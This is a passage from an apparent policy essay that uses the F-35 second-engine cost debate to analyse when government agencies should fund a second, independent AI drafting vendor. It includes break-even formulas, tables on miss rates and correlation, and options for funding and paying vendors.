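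The Pentagon planned two engines for the F-35 as well, one from Pratt & Whitney and one from General Electric and Rolls-Royce. In 2007, the estimated cost to finish developing, buy and maintain the Pratt & Whitney engine alone was $53.4 billion. Sullivan estimated that a second engine would add $3.6 billion to $4.5 billion, including $2.1 billion to $3.0 billion from splitting production. Although $3.6 billion is less than 7 percent of the total, competition would have had to save 10.3 percent to recover it, because the costs came early and many of the savings would have taken decades.

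Official estimates conflicted, and GAO's own changed with each update. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported IDA's figure, and GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2011) compared the Pentagon's three analyses:

| Analysis | Extra cost of a second engine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, early 2007 | | Slightly favoured one engine |
| IDA, 2007 | | Competition must save about 18% |
| GAO, 2007 | $3.6–4.5 billion | Must save 10.3–12.3% |
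| GAO, 2008 | $3.5–4.5 billion | Must save 9–11% |
| Pentagon, late 2009 | | Slightly favoured two engines |
| Pentagon, early 2010 | $2.9 billion through 2016 | Didn't estimate savings |
| GAO, 2010 | $4.5–5.7 billion | Must save 10.1–12.6% |

(GAO's figures are in 2002 dollars, so they aren't directly comparable with the Pentagon's $2.9 billion.)

The 21 percent saved on the earlier engines would have been enough even by IDA's standard, but it is one favourable case. Dominy and colleagues describe a review in which nearly every study found that competition lowered unit costs, but the studies left out start-up costs. Another reviewer argued that the savings disappear once those costs are included.

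The Pentagon cancelled the second engine in April 2011, saying it couldn't afford the $2.9 billion. The makers offered to pay for development themselves through 2012. GAO pointed out that the Pentagon hadn't fully compared the costs and benefits in more than four years, and that competition would rarely look worthwhile if near-term costs always came first. Since the two engines never competed for orders, nobody knows whether the savings would have covered the cost.

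### When a second drafter pays for itself

For an agency, a second drafter is worth keeping if

fall in the miss rate × loss per miss × number of decisions > cost

In an illustrative example, an agency makes 100 decisions a year with AI drafts, and its first drafter leaves out an important option in 30 of them. Each omission costs the public $200,000. A second vendor costs the agency $10,000 per decision, or $1 million a year. That $10,000 includes $1,000 for running the model, $2,000 for 20 hours of an official's time, and $7,000 for the contract, security approval and independence tests.

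If the second drafter is just as good and its misses are independent of the first's, the miss rate falls by 21 points, so the agency avoids 21 misses a year, worth $4.2 million. If the correlation between their misses is 0.8, the miss rate falls by only 4.2 points. The avoided misses are then worth $840,000, a fifth as much and less than the second vendor costs, so the agency should buy the second system in the first case but not in the second.

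Other assumptions give these results:

| How often the second drafter misses | Correlation with the first | Fall in the miss rate | Loss per miss needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 21 points | $48,000 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 10.5 points | $95,000 |
| 30% | 0.8 | 4.2 points | $238,000 |
| 50% | 0 | 15 points | $67,000 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 8.1 points | $123,000 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 1.3 points | $800,000 |

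At the same price, the weaker drafter with a correlation of 0.3 is a better choice than the stronger one with a correlation of 0.8, but a drafter that is both weak and highly correlated is almost worthless.

A second drafter is worth less when the models are better. If each drafter missed the option in only 10 percent of decisions, adding an independent second drafter would lower the miss rate by 9 percentage points instead of 21, and each miss would have to cost $111,000 for the agency to break even.

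The formula also assumes that officials notice the missing option when the second draft includes it. If they notice it only half the time, every break-even figure doubles. The loss per miss may also be smaller than it seems, because public comments might expose the omission later and the agency would then lose only some time. But the calculation leaves out the benefit of reducing the drafter's rent. A rival that moves the rail-safety rule from 8 to 5 helps the official even if neither draft omits anything.

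A new base model needs many more decisions to pay for itself. Suppose 100 such agencies share one, so that it drafts 10,000 decisions a year. Running it and checking its drafts still costs $10,000 per decision, or $100 million in all. These figures are illustrative too:

| Second drafter | Yearly cost of developing it | Misses avoided in a year | Loss per miss needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
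| Existing vendor, as good as the first, correlation 0.8 | None | 420 | $238,000 |
| New frontier model, as good as the first, independent | $5 billion | 2,100 | $2.4 million |
| New small model, misses 50%, correlation 0.3 | $50 million | 813 | $185,000 |

The $5 billion matches what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, and the $50 million is a guess at what a frugal national team might need. On these numbers, a modest model trained on different material is a better investment than trying to match the leaders, and slightly better than a similar vendor that needs no development. But this depends heavily on the correlation. If it were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the small model would break even only at $1.2 million per miss. A government should therefore test an early version on past rules before paying for several years of development.

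### Who should pay?

Agencies will tend to spend too little on a second drafter, partly because someone else usually bears the loss from a draft's flaws. If a rail rule leaves out the workers who repair the track at night, the omission harms those workers, while the second vendor's $1 million comes out of the agency's budget.

Another reason is that agencies share the benefit of having the drafter available. If one agency had to fund the small model alone, each miss would have to cost more than $6 million to justify the expense. If 100 agencies split the cost, they would come out slightly ahead if each miss cost $200,000. But each agency would do better if the other 99 paid to develop the model and it paid only for its own drafts.

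The Pentagon, for example, stopped requesting money for a second F-35 engine in its 2007 budget, and GAO concluded that the Pentagon wanted the money for more immediate priorities. Congress kept funding the second engine through 2010. Dominy and colleagues note that studies of second sources usually judge one programme at a time and ignore the benefit to later ones, which an individual buyer has least reason to pay for. Congress isn't a neutral judge of that benefit, though, since a second source also spreads work over more legislators' districts.

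There are three main ways to divide the bill:

- **Buyers** can pay for the extra drafts they use. This works for an existing vendor, because the cost is small and the agency sees much of the benefit. It won't finance a new base model.
- **Taxpayers** can pay for the model through a central fund. This suits a benefit spread over the whole public, but the money depends on each year's budget, and whoever controls it gains influence over the drafter.
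- **A levy** on government spending on AI could give the fund a steadier income. If agencies spent $2.5 billion a year on AI, a levy of 2 percent would raise the $50 million for the small model. Agencies that already keep two independent drafters could pay less, since they help keep a second developer in business.

Taxpayers would still pay for a levy, because agencies would fund it from their budgets or vendors would add it to their prices. Its advantage is that an agency with only one drafter would see a cost for that choice.

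How vendors are paid also matters. According to *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement*, theory suggests that splitting production between two bidders gives them strong incentives to collude unless each is unsure of the other's costs. Dominy and colleagues recommend that buyers give the better bidder a larger share and keep the option of giving a very expensive bidder nothing. For drafting, the fund could pay each vendor a basic fee for staying available and a modest bonus when an official picks its draft. It could also end the basic fee for a vendor that rarely catches anything the other missed.
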